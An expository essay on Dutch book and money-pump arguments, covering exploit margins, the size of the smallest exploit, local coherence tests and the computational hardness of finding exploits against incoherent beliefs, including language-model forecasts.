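# Whether hard-to-find incoherence can be exploited in practice

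## Dutch books, money pumps and the cost of finding them

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at an agent's own prices, that together lose the agent money in every possible outcome. A money pump is a series of trades that takes an agent with circular preferences back to what they started with, minus some money. Philosophers, statisticians and economists use them to argue that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability and that preferences should not be circular. An exploit here means either one, and the exploiter is whoever or whatever offers the bets or trades and gains from them.

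Dutch book and money pump arguments show that an agent with incoherent beliefs or preferences can be exploited in principle. The agent loses money only if someone finds the exploit. Finding one takes mental arithmetic when there are three prices, but with thousands of interlocking claims, the search may cost more than the exploit could earn.

### Beliefs as betting prices

Dutch book arguments use the prices at which an agent would bet to measure the agent's beliefs. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If Anna would either buy or sell the ticket for 60 cents, she treats rain as 60% likely. The dollar is the stake, and her degree of belief is the price divided by the stake, here 0.6. Assuming that she would take either side at a single price is a strong assumption, and bookmakers don't do so, but it translates her belief into a price at which someone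 else can trade against her.

Prices that behave like probabilities follow three rules. No price is negative. A ticket on a claim that is certain to be true costs the full stake. And when two claims cannot both be true, a ticket on "one or the other" costs as much as the two separate tickets together. Breaking any of these rules lets someone else make a guaranteed profit. If Anna charges 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar whether or not it rains, the buyer is certain to gain 10 cents. If she breaks the third rule, the exploiter buys whichever is cheaper, the combined ticket or the two separate ones, and sells her the other.

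The general result goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). As Andrews (2026) states it in *Revealed Rationality*, an agent's prices for a finite set of claims allow no Dutch book if and only if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. Such prices are called coherent. Both directions matter, since becoming coherent would have little point if coherent agents faced sure losses too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that coherent agents do not face sure losses, at least when the exploiter may place only finitely many bets.

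### A Dutch book in three bets

Probabilities can be incoherent even when each one looks reasonable alone. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models for probabilities about a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in units of the stock's recent standard deviation. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The wide range is the two narrow ones joined together, so its probability should be their sum, 0.7833. The model's figure is 0.0334 too high.

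Now treat the probabilities as prices. The exploiter buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, at a total cost of 0.2611, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. That leaves them 0.0111 ahead before the market opens, and nothing the stock does afterwards can change it:

| Where the return falls | Received on the narrow ranges | Paid out on the wide range | Gain from the initial trades | Net profit |
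|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |
| Anywhere else | 0 | 0 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |

Andrews and Sarkar chose this case because it was particularly incoherent. The profit is hypothetical, because nobody can actually trade against the model's forecasts, and it measures their incoherence, not their accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

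### The margin

Why a third of a ticket, and not a thousand tickets? Because the guaranteed loss from a Dutch book grows without limit as the bets get bigger, as De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, explain, so any comparison between agents needs a cap on the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake at 1. The margin of an exploit is the profit it guarantees per unit of total stake, and the margin of a set of prices is the largest that any exploit can achieve against them:

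$$\text{margin}(p) \;=\; \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \;\; \min_{j} \;\; \sum_i b_i \,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

In this formula, $p_i$ is the agent's price for claim $i$, and $b_i$ is the exploiter's stake on it, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. The index $j$ runs over the atoms, which are the finest outcomes that the claims can distinguish. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if claim $i$ is true in atom $j$ and 0 if it is false. For any set of bets, the guaranteed profit is the lowest total profit across the atoms, and the formula gives the highest guaranteed profit that any set of bets within the cap can achieve. In the stock example, three bets of one third each use the whole cap and guarantee a profit of 0.0111.

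The margin also measures how far the prices are from being coherent. In the stock example, the way to make the prices add up while keeping the largest single correction as small as possible is to raise each narrow price by 0.0111 and lower the wide price by 0.0111. That largest correction equals the margin, both here and in general.

Half of the reason is that the margin cannot exceed the distance. Against coherent prices, every set of bets fails to make a profit in at least one atom. If the agent's prices all lie within 0.0111 of coherent ones, a total stake of 1 can gain at most 0.0111 from the difference.

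The other half follows from a game in which the exploiter chooses the bets, an opponent chooses a probability distribution over the atoms, and the exploiter receives the expected profit. If the exploiter moves first, the opponent puts all the probability on the atom that is worst for those bets, and the exploiter's best result is the margin. If the opponent moves first, the exploiter puts the whole stake on the claim where price and probability differ most, so the opponent minimizes this largest difference by choosing the nearest coherent prices. The minimax theorem from game theory guarantees that the order of moves makes no difference here, so the margin equals the minimized difference.

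De Bona and Finger (2014) had already proved a more general version of the equality in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, which also covers conditional bets and agents who quote a range of prices instead of a single price.

A small fee can therefore protect an incoherent agent. If the agent charges a fee proportional to the stake on every bet, an exploit is profitable only when the fee is smaller than the margin. With a fee of 1.2 cents per dollar staked, the exploiter would lose money on the three stock bets.

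De Bona and Staffel prefer a different cap, which limits each bet to a stake of 1 and leaves the total free. The largest sure loss then equals the sum of the corrections, which is 0.0334 in the stock example. They object that a measure based on capping the total reflects only the worst fault in an agent's beliefs and ignores milder faults elsewhere. That objection is fair if the aim is to grade the agent, but it hardly matters to an exploiter with limited funds, who will put the money where the return is best. The freedom to vary the size of each bet does matter to an exploiter. De Bona and Finger show that if the exploiter may only buy one whole ticket, sell one or abstain on each claim, some incoherent agents are safe from any Dutch book.

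### Preferences and money pumps

For preferences, coherence means the absence of cycles. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first money pump in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955) and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey. Suppose Ben prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and owns A. The exploiter offers him C in exchange for A and a small fee. Ben prefers C, so he pays. The exploiter then offers him B for C and another small fee, and then A for B and a third fee. Ben now has A again and is three fees poorer. If his preferences have not changed, the exploiter can repeat the trades.

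Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) extends this method to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, a much stricter standard than avoiding cyclic preferences.

Economists have measures for money pumps that serve roughly the same purpose as the margin. The measures rely on preferences inferred from what a consumer buys at different prices and what the consumer could have afforded but did not choose. Andrews discusses indices of how much money an adversary could in principle extract from someone whose purchases reveal a cycle of preferences. These indices are positive exactly when the purchases fail the standard test of whether they could maximize some utility function. Unlike the margin, the indices can jump when the consumer's purchases change only slightly.

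### From existence to search

The "sure loss" in a Dutch book is sure only if somebody places the bets and settles them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways an incoherent agent might escape it. The agent may refuse to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may even profit, because reversing the bets guarantees a gain. Some of these escapes disappear if the agent must post prices and accept whatever bets an opponent chooses. Even then, as Kennedy and Chihara observed in 1979, the opponent might need to know a very complicated logical truth to make a book against the agent.

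The theorems imply that an exploit exists, but not that anyone can find it, and this is the gap that matters for exploitation in practice. Three quantities are easy to confuse here: the margin, the exploit size (the number of separate bets or trades in the exploit), and the search cost (the queries, computation and money that go into finding the exploit, not carrying it out). Almost any combination of high and low values of the three is possible.

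An agent might give a price of 0.5 to a mathematical statement that is in fact a theorem but hasn't been proved yet. An exploiter needs only one bet, buying the ticket for half its stake and being certain to collect the whole. The margin is 0.5, some 45 times that in the stock example. But the exploiter needs a proof to know whether to buy or sell, and finding one could take decades. The agent may therefore be quite safe, even though the exploit is as small as possible and its margin is enormous.

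A lottery can show the opposite pattern. Suppose exactly one of 100 tickets will win, and the agent prices each at 0.009, so the prices add up to 0.9 instead of 1. To guarantee a profit, the exploiter must buy all 100 tickets, because any ticket left out could be the winner. Any 99 of the prices are coherent by themselves. The margin is only 0.001 per ticket, but finding the exploit requires only adding up the prices.

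Even within a single set of prices, the exploit with the fewest bets may not have the largest margin. In an example adapted from De Bona and Finger, an agent prices "rain with wind" at 0.51, "rain without wind" at 0.50 and "rain" at 0.80. In the smallest exploit, which uses two bets, the exploiter sells the agent half a ticket on each of the first two claims, which cannot both be true, for a margin of 0.005. With three bets, the exploiter sells a third of a ticket on each of the first two claims and buys a third of a ticket on "rain", which raises the margin to 0.07. If the price of "rain with wind" then drops to 0.50, the two-bet exploit disappears, but the three-bet exploit still has a margin of about 0.067. An exploiter who checks claims only two at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent had become coherent.

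In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) makes this dependence on size explicit by asking what margin is open to a trader who may bet on at most $k$ related claims. The margin never shrinks as $k$ increases. In the lottery it is zero for every $k$ up to 99 and 0.001 at 100. The preprint has a single author, but this part rests on established results. For a fixed $k$, the amount of checking stays manageable as the number of claims grows, but no efficient general method is known for checking all the claims at once.

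The search was easy in the stock example because Andrews and Sarkar wrote the questions themselves and knew exactly how the claims were related. There were also only 14 claims, all combinations of four ranges of return, and a computer can solve a problem of that size almost instantly. An exploiter facing an agent with opinions about everything has no such list and must first work out which opinions are related.

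A common argument holds that capable AI systems will tend to become coherent because incoherent ones can be exploited. This pressure is weaker than the theorems alone would suggest if finding the exploits costs more than they yield, and a very capable system might then remain incoherent wherever the search is too expensive.

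## How many bets or trades the smallest exploit needs

The simplest way to look for an exploit is to check small sets of claims or options one after another. This only works if the smallest exploit is small, because 1,000 claims form about half a million pairs, 166 million triples and more than 8 trillion sets of five. Exploits of preferences usually are small. If an agent strictly ranks every pair of options, a money pump never needs more than three trades. A Dutch book, which exploits beliefs, has no such fixed limit and may need a huge number of bets even when it is very profitable.

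### Three trades are enough if the agent ranks every pair

Suppose an agent prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$, $x_2$ to $x_3$, and so on up to $x_n$, which they prefer to $x_1$. If, for any two options, they strictly prefer one to the other, then they also have a preference cycle of just three options.

The exploiter can shorten a longer cycle by asking the agent whether they prefer $x_1$ or $x_3$. If they prefer $x_3$, then $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ form a cycle of three. If they prefer $x_1$, the exploiter can drop $x_2$, because $x_1, x_3, x_4, \ldots, x_n$ is a cycle with one option fewer. Repeating this step shortens the cycle until only three options remain.

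Every chord starts at $x_1$, so $x_1$ is still in the final cycle. This helps the exploiter, who has to start with something the agent already owns. The exploiter can also shorten the cycle faster than one option at a time by asking the agent to compare $x_1$ with an option halfway round. Either answer leaves a cycle about half as long, so ten questions are enough to cut a cycle of 1,000 options down to three.

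The shorter pump may earn less per round, since it has only three trades and the agent may care little about the difference between $x_1$ and the option at the other end of a chord. But the exploiter can run it repeatedly.

A long cycle can therefore exist without a short one only if there are pairs that the agent does not rank or is indifferent between. Suppose Clara is comparing four flats. She prefers A to B because it is brighter, B to C because it is quieter, C to D because it is cheaper, and D to A because it is closer to her work. She has not ranked A against C or B against D, and she refuses to swap one for the other in either pair. No three of the flats form a cycle, so a money pump against her needs four trades. If she came to prefer either A or C to the other, there would be a cycle of three.

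For indifference, take Dan, who is comparing four laptops on four criteria:

| Criterion | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| Price | A, B, C, D |
| Weight | B, C, D, A |
| Battery | C, D, A, B |
| Screen | D, A, B, C |

Dan prefers whichever of two laptops wins on more criteria. A beats B on three of the four criteria, and B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A by the same margin. A and C tie at two each, as do B and D, so Dan's preferences contain a cycle of four laptops but no cycle of three.

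Dan's indifference protects him less than Clara's refusal to compare protects her. If Dan owns A, the exploiter can charge him a fee to swap it for D, charge another fee to swap D for C, and then offer him A for C at no charge. Dan has no particular reason to accept or refuse the last swap, but if he accepts, he is two fees poorer after three trades. Similarly, some set of three options is enough to pump any incoherent agent who ranks every pair, with ties allowed, and accepts swaps between tied options.

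### A limit from the number of outcomes

For beliefs, the number of outcomes the claims can distinguish limits how many bets the smallest Dutch book needs. This limit comes from Helly's theorem about convex sets, which are sets that contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. In a plane, if every three sets in a finite collection of convex sets share a point, then a single point is in all of them. In $d$ dimensions, the same holds with $d+1$ in place of three.

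A football team can win, draw or lose a match. Two numbers specify a probability distribution over these three outcomes, because the probabilities sum to 1, so each distribution corresponds to a point in a triangle. The distributions that agree with any one of the agent's prices, say for "win" or for "win or draw", form a straight line across the triangle. The prices are coherent exactly when all these lines share a point. By Helly's theorem, all the lines share a point if every three of them do, so an incoherent agent must have a set of at most three prices that is incoherent by itself.

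With $N$ atoms, the distributions form a shape of $N-1$ dimensions, so by the same argument some Dutch book uses at most $N$ claims. A standard result about linear programs (the optimization problems that compute margins) gives the same limit for the exploit with the largest margin.

This limit is useful when there are few outcomes. With four ranges of return, for example, four bets are always enough to exploit the stock prices. The limit is sometimes exact, as in the lottery with 100 possible winners, where the exploit needed all 100 bets.

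A set of $n$ yes-or-no questions can have up to $2^n$ combinations of answers, or atoms. For twenty questions, that is up to 1,048,576 atoms. No Dutch book needs more bets than there are claims, so if an agent prices a few hundred claims about those questions, an upper limit of a million bets is no help.

### Long rings have thin margins

The agent prices $n$ claims about $n$ coins, where $x_i$ is the face of coin $i$, heads or tails. The first $n-1$ claims are "$x_1 = x_2$", "$x_2 = x_3$" and so on up to "$x_{n-1} = x_n$", and the last is "$x_n$ differs from $x_1$". The equalities together imply that the first and last coins match, so the $n$ claims cannot all be true, but any $n-1$ of them can be true together.

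Suppose the agent prices each claim at $1-e$, where $e$ is a small doubt. The exploiter sells the agent one ticket on each claim, receives $n(1-e)$ and pays out at most $n-1$. Dividing the guaranteed profit by the total stake of $n$ gives the margin:

$$\frac{n(1-e)-(n-1)}{n} \;=\; \frac{1-ne}{n} \;=\; \frac{1}{n}-e$$

No other exploit has a larger margin. If exactly one claim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, every claim has probability $1-1/n$. The agent's prices differ from these coherent prices by only $1/n-e$, and the margin cannot exceed that difference.

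With a doubt of 0.1 about each claim, the results are:

| Number of claims | Received for the tickets | Largest possible payout | Guaranteed profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.233 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The exploit no longer works with ten claims, because the prices are then coherent. Ten doubts of 10% add up to 100%, which is just enough to allow certainty that one of the claims is false.

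The calculation relies on the rule that if $N$ claims cannot all be true, their probabilities add up to at most $N-1$. *Logical Bell Inequalities* (Abramsky and Hardy, 2012) uses this rule to study quantum physics. In one of its examples, a ring of four claims, two experimenters each receive one particle of a pair. One chooses between measurements $a$ and $a'$, and the other between $b$ and $b'$. Quantum mechanics gives a probability of 1 that $a$ and $b$ have the same result, 3/4 that $a$ and $b'$ do, 3/4 that $a'$ and $b$ do, and 3/4 that $a'$ and $b'$ differ. The four claims cannot all be true, so the rule allows a total of at most 3, but these probabilities add up to 3.25. As betting prices, they would have a margin of 1/16. Nobody can collect it, because each run of the experiment makes only one of the four pairs of measurements and so never settles all four bets.

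Long rings have small margins for a reason that applies to every Dutch book. If the smallest exploit against an agent takes $s$ bets, its margin is at most $1/s$. Any $s-1$ of the prices are coherent, since otherwise a smaller exploit would exist, so for each claim there is a distribution that matches the agent's prices for all the others. The average of these $s$ distributions differs from each price by at most $1/s$, because $s-1$ of them match the price and the remaining one differs from it by at most 1. A fee of 1.2 cents per dollar staked, which was enough to protect the stock prices, therefore makes the smallest exploit unprofitable whenever it needs more than 83 bets.

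The exploiter can also shorten a ring by asking about a chord, just as with preferences. With five coins and a doubt of 0.1, the exploiter can ask the agent to price "$x_1 = x_3$". Coins 1 and 3 can differ only if coin 1 differs from coin 2 or coin 2 differs from coin 3. The agent gives each of those a probability of 0.1, so the new price must be at least 0.8. But "$x_1 = x_3$" also forms a ring of four with the three claims on the other side of the circle. Those four prices can add up to at most 3, and the other three add up to 2.7, so the new price must be at most 0.3.

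No price satisfies both conditions, so whatever the agent answers, a shorter ring is incoherent. Pricing a second chord reduces that ring to three claims. The agent can choose answers that divide the incoherence into smaller amounts, but once they have priced both chords from coin 1, some three-bet exploit has a margin of at least 0.055. A long ring mainly protects an agent who has no opinion about the chords, much as Clara is safe from a three-trade pump while she declines to compare A with C.

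### A large exploit with a large margin

Some long exploits survive both doubt and further questions. The standard examples use parity equations, which state whether an even or odd number of certain claims are true. Let each letter be 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let only evenness or oddness matter when adding, so that 1 + 1 counts as 0. Then consider:

$$a+b+c=0,\qquad a+d+e=1,\qquad b+d+f=0,\qquad c+e+f=0$$

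Any three of these equations can hold together, but all four cannot, because every letter appears twice, so the left-hand sides add up to an even number, while the right-hand sides add up to 1. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) traces the construction to Tseitin, who used this principle in 1968 to build arbitrarily large contradictions in which any fixed number of the parts are consistent.

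Random equations make the contradiction much more profitable. Suppose there are $n$ claims and $8n$ equations. Each equation involves three claims chosen at random, and a coin toss decides whether the number of true claims among them must be even or odd. According to *Tight Size-Degree Bounds for Sums-of-Squares Proofs* (2015), when $n$ is large, with high probability at most $6n$ of these equations can hold at once.

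This follows from a counting argument. For any one way of making the $n$ claims true or false, each equation has an even chance of holding, and the chance that more than three quarters of the equations ($6n$) hold is at most $e^{-n}$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. There are $2^n$ ways to make the claims true or false, or about $e^{0.69n}$, so the chance that any of them satisfies more than $6n$ equations is at most about $e^{-0.31n}$. For 100 claims, that is less than one in a trillion.

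If the agent is certain of every equation and prices each at 1, the exploiter can sell one ticket on each, receive $8n$ and pay out at most $6n$, a margin of at least 1/4 per ticket. The margin rises with more equations per claim. Atserias and Dawar (2018), in *Definable Inapproximability*, construct systems in which little more than half of the equations can hold together, which brings the margin close to one half. It cannot exceed one half, because tossing a coin for each claim gives every equation a probability of 0.5, so prices of 0.5 throughout are coherent.

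Ring and parity exploits both follow from a generalization of Abramsky and Hardy's rule. If at most $K$ of a list of claims can hold together, their probabilities must add up to at most $K$, as Abramsky (2020) explains in *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*. For the ring, $K$ is one less than the number of claims; for the random equations, it can be little more than half that number. Abramsky also reports a converse. If an agent's probabilities are coherent within overlapping groups of questions and agree where the groups overlap, but are incoherent as a whole, then some list of claims, possibly with repeats, breaks this rule.

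Yet checking small sets of the random equations reveals no incoherence. If the system is large, any small set of equations almost certainly includes a claim that appears in only one of them. That equation can be set aside, because the lone claim can be given whichever truth value makes the equation hold, whatever the others require. The same step can be repeated on the remaining equations until none are left. Every small set is therefore coherent even at a price of 1, and "small" can mean any number chosen in advance, provided the system is large enough.

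This large margin is consistent with the limit of $1/s$, which applies only to the smallest exploit, because the margin comes from selling tickets on every equation. Even if the agent has some doubt and prices each of the $8n$ equations at 0.9, selling it tickets on all of them guarantees at least 0.15 per unit of stake, although the same doubt was enough to make a ring of ten coherent.

### Finding the contradiction by elimination

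Despite its size, this contradiction is easy to find when the agent is certain of every equation. Adding two equations that share a claim cancels that claim. Gaussian elimination repeats this, removing one claim after another, until some combination of equations reduces to 0 = 1. The equations in that combination cannot all be true, so selling the agent an equal number of tickets on each is a Dutch book. For the random systems above, the amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of claims, which is manageable for thousands of claims.

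However, this method needs certainty. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) describes Gaussian elimination as very brittle because it no longer helps if the truth values only have to satisfy almost all of the equations.

The same problem affects an exploiter when the agent prices each equation at 0.9. Elimination still produces a contradictory set, but if that set has more than ten equations, selling tickets on it alone no longer guarantees a profit. Selling tickets on the whole system does, but the exploiter can't know this without knowing that far fewer than all of the equations can hold together. Elimination does not show that, and Atserias and Dawar note that working out how many can hold together is hard in general. The exploiter can use the counting argument instead, but only if they know that the equations are random.

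So doubt removes the exploit in a long ring, but in a dense parity system it leaves most of the margin and removes the quick proof that the profit is guaranteed.

### Coherence up to k claims

An agent's prices are $k$-locally coherent if every set of at most $k$ claims is coherent on its own. A ring of $n$ claims with little enough doubt is $(n-1)$-locally coherent but incoherent as a whole. For the random parity equations, local coherence can hold for any fixed $k$ while the margin is close to one half.

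In some arrangements, though, local checks are enough. Suppose an agent gives coherent probabilities for the four combinations of rain or no rain today and tomorrow, and also for the four combinations tomorrow and the day after. Both sets imply the same probability of rain tomorrow. Then there is always a joint distribution over all three days. As *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) describes, one can glue the two distributions together where they overlap:

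$$P(a,b,c) \;=\; \frac{P(a,b)\,P(b,c)}{P(b)}$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the weather on the three days. If $P(b)$ is zero, the joint probability is zero too. If the agent also has opinions about the weather today and the day after tomorrow together, the three pairs form a cycle, and their probabilities may not fit into a single joint distribution.

Nikolai Vorob'ev showed in 1962 that agreement on overlaps guarantees a joint distribution if and only if the groups of questions are acyclic. *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) explains that an arrangement is acyclic if it can be built by adding one question at a time, each to only one of the largest groups. Chains and trees can be built this way, unlike rings. If an agent's opinions have an acyclic structure, an exploiter only needs to look within each group and compare the groups that overlap.

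Agents built from several parts may not have such a structure. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) studies systems of several language-model components and adjusts each component's probabilities to be coherent over its own claims. No Dutch book then works against any single component, but one can still work against their combined prices.

#### The Sherali–Adams hierarchy

For arrangements with cycles, computer scientists use a series of increasingly strict tests that Hanif Sherali and Warren Adams introduced in 1990. Level $r$ requires a separate distribution over each group of at most $r$ questions, rather than one distribution over all $n$ questions. *Sparsest Cut on Bounded Treewidth Graphs* (2013) states that these distributions must agree wherever the groups overlap. *Lower bounds for CSP refutation by SDP hierarchies* (2016) notes that the test is exact at level $n$.

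The Sherali–Adams test counts questions rather than claims. It is stronger than checking each small set of claims separately because it requires the probabilities for overlapping sets of questions to agree. In the ring, checking sets of claims exposes the incoherence only when a set includes the entire ring. The Sherali–Adams test exposes it at level three, however long the ring is, because that level requires probabilities for all the chords, and none are consistent with the ring's claims.

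Dragonevskiy connects tests like these to exploiters. His dictionary matches traders limited to $k$ related claims with one level of a "Sherali-Adams-style" hierarchy. An agent is safe from all these traders exactly when the agent's prices pass the corresponding local tests.

Dragonevskiy's levels match the original hierarchy only loosely, because his traders may use only sets of claims that fit a listed rule of inference, such as a claim and its negation for $k=2$, or two claims and their conjunction for $k=3$. An agent could be safe from all the traders at level $k$ without being $k$-locally coherent, if its incoherence lies in a set of claims that fits no listed rule. For the same reason, his statement that the top level captures full coherence holds only if the traders at that level may bet on all the claims at once.

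Dragonevskiy credits earlier work for the equality between margin and distance, the geometry of the local tests, and the results on how hard full coherence is to check. He claims that the dictionary is new, and so is its consequence that an agent with limited computation can be coherent only up to some level. He says the paper has had no external peer review.

An agent can have coherent prices even though arbitrary prices are hard to check for coherence. For example, pricing every parity equation at 0.5 is coherent and takes no effort. The difficulty arises for agents who want their prices to reflect what they know, so the claimed consequence is too strong.

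#### Where the local tests fail

Even the stronger Sherali–Adams test fails to detect the incoherence in random parity equations when there are not too many of them. With three claims per equation and up to roughly $n^{1.5}$ random equations, the results in *Lower bounds for CSP refutation by SDP hierarchies* imply that the test at any fixed level still allows every equation to have probability 1. An agent could therefore answer every further question about small groups of claims, with all the answers agreeing on their overlaps, and still be certain of every equation in a system where only about half can be true together. Asking about extra chords, which broke up the ring, doesn't help the exploiter here.

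*An Approximate Cauchy-Schwarz Inequality and Improved Bounds for Sherali-Adams Refutation* (2026) proves that once the number of random equations on $n$ claims is somewhat above $n^{1.5}$, a fixed level is enough to certify that little more than half of them can hold. For 10,000 claims, that threshold is around a million equations, or 100 per claim. An agent who is certain of more equations is therefore easier to catch with local tests, because the equations overlap more.

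These lower bounds don't measure how long a well-chosen method would take. Gaussian elimination finds the contradiction on either side of the dividing line if the agent is certain of the equations, because it combines equations from the whole system instead of examining small groups. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (2026), which studies parity equations with some errors in them, calls such bounds "meaningless" for that problem, since even the simplest algorithms include an elimination step and so fall outside the classes that the bounds cover. An agent could therefore be safe from every trader limited to $k$ claims and still lose to one who uses elimination.

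## The computation needed to find an exploit

Gaussian elimination quickly detects the incoherence of an agent who is certain of contradictory parity equations, but computer scientists know of no efficient method for checking whether an arbitrary set of prices is coherent, and they expect that none exists. The same is true of a large family of related problems. Computers still solve many large problems from this family every day, so the difficulty of the computation makes some incoherent agents much harder to exploit than others.

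### A linear program over every outcome

If the exploiter can list all the atoms, finding the best Dutch book is routine. The formula for the margin becomes a linear program, in which the exploiter chooses the stakes $b_i$ and a guaranteed profit $t$:

$$\text{maximize } t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)\;\ge\; t \ \text{ for every atom } j, \qquad \sum_i |b_i|\le 1$$

Each atom adds the condition that the bets must earn at least $t$ if that atom is true. Solving a linear program takes polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size.

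The number of conditions makes an exploit hard to find. In *Against the Possibility of a Formal Account of Rationality*, Lingamneni (2013) gives the example of whether he will eat falafel for lunch on each day of January. Even these 31 yes-or-no questions have 2,147,483,648 possible outcomes.

The exploiter can often avoid writing out the whole list. They can find good bets against a few outcomes, look for another outcome in which those bets lose, add it to the list and try again. Finger and De Bona, in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2011), pose a puzzle that shows how this works. At least two of three friends are at the bar every night, and each friend claims to go on only 60% of nights. Taking the first fact as given and the claims as prices of 0.6, the search could run as follows:

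| Outcomes listed so far | Best bet against them | An outcome in which it loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Buy a ticket on the first friend (a guess) | Only the second and third go |
| One | Sell a ticket on the first friend | Only the first and third go |
| Two | Buy a ticket on the third friend | Only the first and second go |
| Three | Buy a third of a ticket on each friend | None |

The last set of bets costs 0.6 and pays at least two thirds, so it is a Dutch book with a margin of about 0.067. The friends cannot all be telling the truth.

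An earlier paper also called *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) shows that this kind of search needs few rounds. If the exploiter revises the bets in the right way, the number of rounds for $m$ claims grows roughly as $m^2 \log m$, even though the number of outcomes may be exponential. The hard part is the step in the right-hand column of the table, finding an outcome in which the bets lose. The exploiter has to find the truth values that make the total payout worst for the exploiter, which is a well-known hard problem called maximum satisfiability.

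### Why no method is fast for all prices

In computer science, probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of checking whether an agent's prices are coherent. It generalizes ordinary satisfiability, the problem of checking whether every claim on a list can be true at the same time. If an agent prices every claim at 1, the prices are coherent exactly when the claims can all be true together. Any method for checking coherence therefore also solves satisfiability.

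Satisfiability is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because an efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

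Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete too, even when each claim is a single statement or joins two with "or". This is surprising because ordinary satisfiability is easy for such claims. Their proof uses the problem of coloring a network with three colors, which is the same as fitting exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once. Suppose an agent has no idea when each exam will take place and gives it a one-third probability of being in each slot. The agent is also certain that no exam is in two slots and that no two exams with a student in common share a slot.

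These opinions are coherent if and only if a timetable without clashes exists. If there is one, moving every exam one slot later, and those in the last slot to the first, gives a second timetable, and repeating the move gives a third. Assigning probability one third to each timetable matches all the agent's opinions. Conversely, if the opinions are coherent, any outcome with positive probability must place every exam in exactly one slot without a clash. An agent whose opinions look sensible may therefore be incoherent because no such timetable exists, and discovering this could take an enormous amount of computation.

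Lingamneni gives a reduction that uses betting directly. A seller offers $n$ bets, each on a combination of three statements, such as "$p$ is true, $q$ is false and $r$ is true". Each bet costs 1 dollar and pays $n+1$ dollars if the combination occurs. A buyer who takes all the bets pays $n$ dollars, so one winning bet guarantees a profit of at least 1 dollar.

The whole set is a Dutch book against the seller if, in every possible outcome, at least one bet wins. That happens exactly when joining all $n$ combinations with "or" gives a tautology, a claim that is true whatever the facts are. Otherwise, there is an outcome in which every bet loses. Any purchase loses money in that outcome, so no selection of the bets is a Dutch book.

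Three statements have eight combinations of truth values. If the seller offers a bet on each of the eight, the buyer pays 8 dollars and always collects 9. If the seller leaves one combination out, the buyer pays 7 dollars and usually collects 8, but loses all 7 dollars if the missing combination occurs. Checking whether a combination is missing is easy with three statements, but with hundreds of statements and thousands of bets it is as hard as satisfiability.

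Under the exponential time hypothesis, which is unproved but widely believed, every method that always gives the right answer needs exponential time on some sets of these bets. The best guarantee that Lingamneni cites for the underlying satisfiability problem is around $2^{0.416n}$ steps, where $n$ is now the number of statements. That is about 3 trillion steps for 100 statements, which a computer can manage, but nearly 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> for 300.

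The reduction proves that finding a Dutch book can be hard, but the profit from finding one may be tiny. Paying 1 dollar to win $n+1$ is the same as buying a one-dollar ticket for $1/(n+1)$. If only one bet is sure to win, buying equal amounts of all of them guarantees a profit of $1/(n(n+1))$ per unit of stake. With 1,000 bets, that is about a millionth, which almost any fee would exceed.

Many sets of claims are easy to check. Lingamneni points out that if every bet is on a single statement or its negation, and the statements are independent, the exploiter only has to sort the bets by statement and compare their prices. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also give an efficient method for claims about pairs of statements when the connections between the statements form a tree.

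Preference cycles are also easy to find if the exploiter can list the options and knows the agent's preferences between them. A computer can find a cycle or rule one out by following those preferences from option to option, which takes time roughly proportional to the number of comparisons. The exploiter can check the cycle by reading through it. Beliefs are harder because a Dutch book has to make a profit in every outcome.

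### Proving that a Dutch book is one

A certificate is a quickly checkable proof that prices are coherent, or that they are not. Coherent prices always have one. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that if any probability distribution agrees with an agent's prices for $m$ claims, then so does one that gives positive probability to at most $m+1$ outcomes. An agent with coherent prices for 1,000 claims about 100 yes-or-no questions can therefore prove their coherence by listing at most 1,001 outcomes and their probabilities, even though there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> outcomes. If the three friends had each claimed to go on two thirds of nights, the proof would be three equally likely outcomes, with a different friend absent in each.

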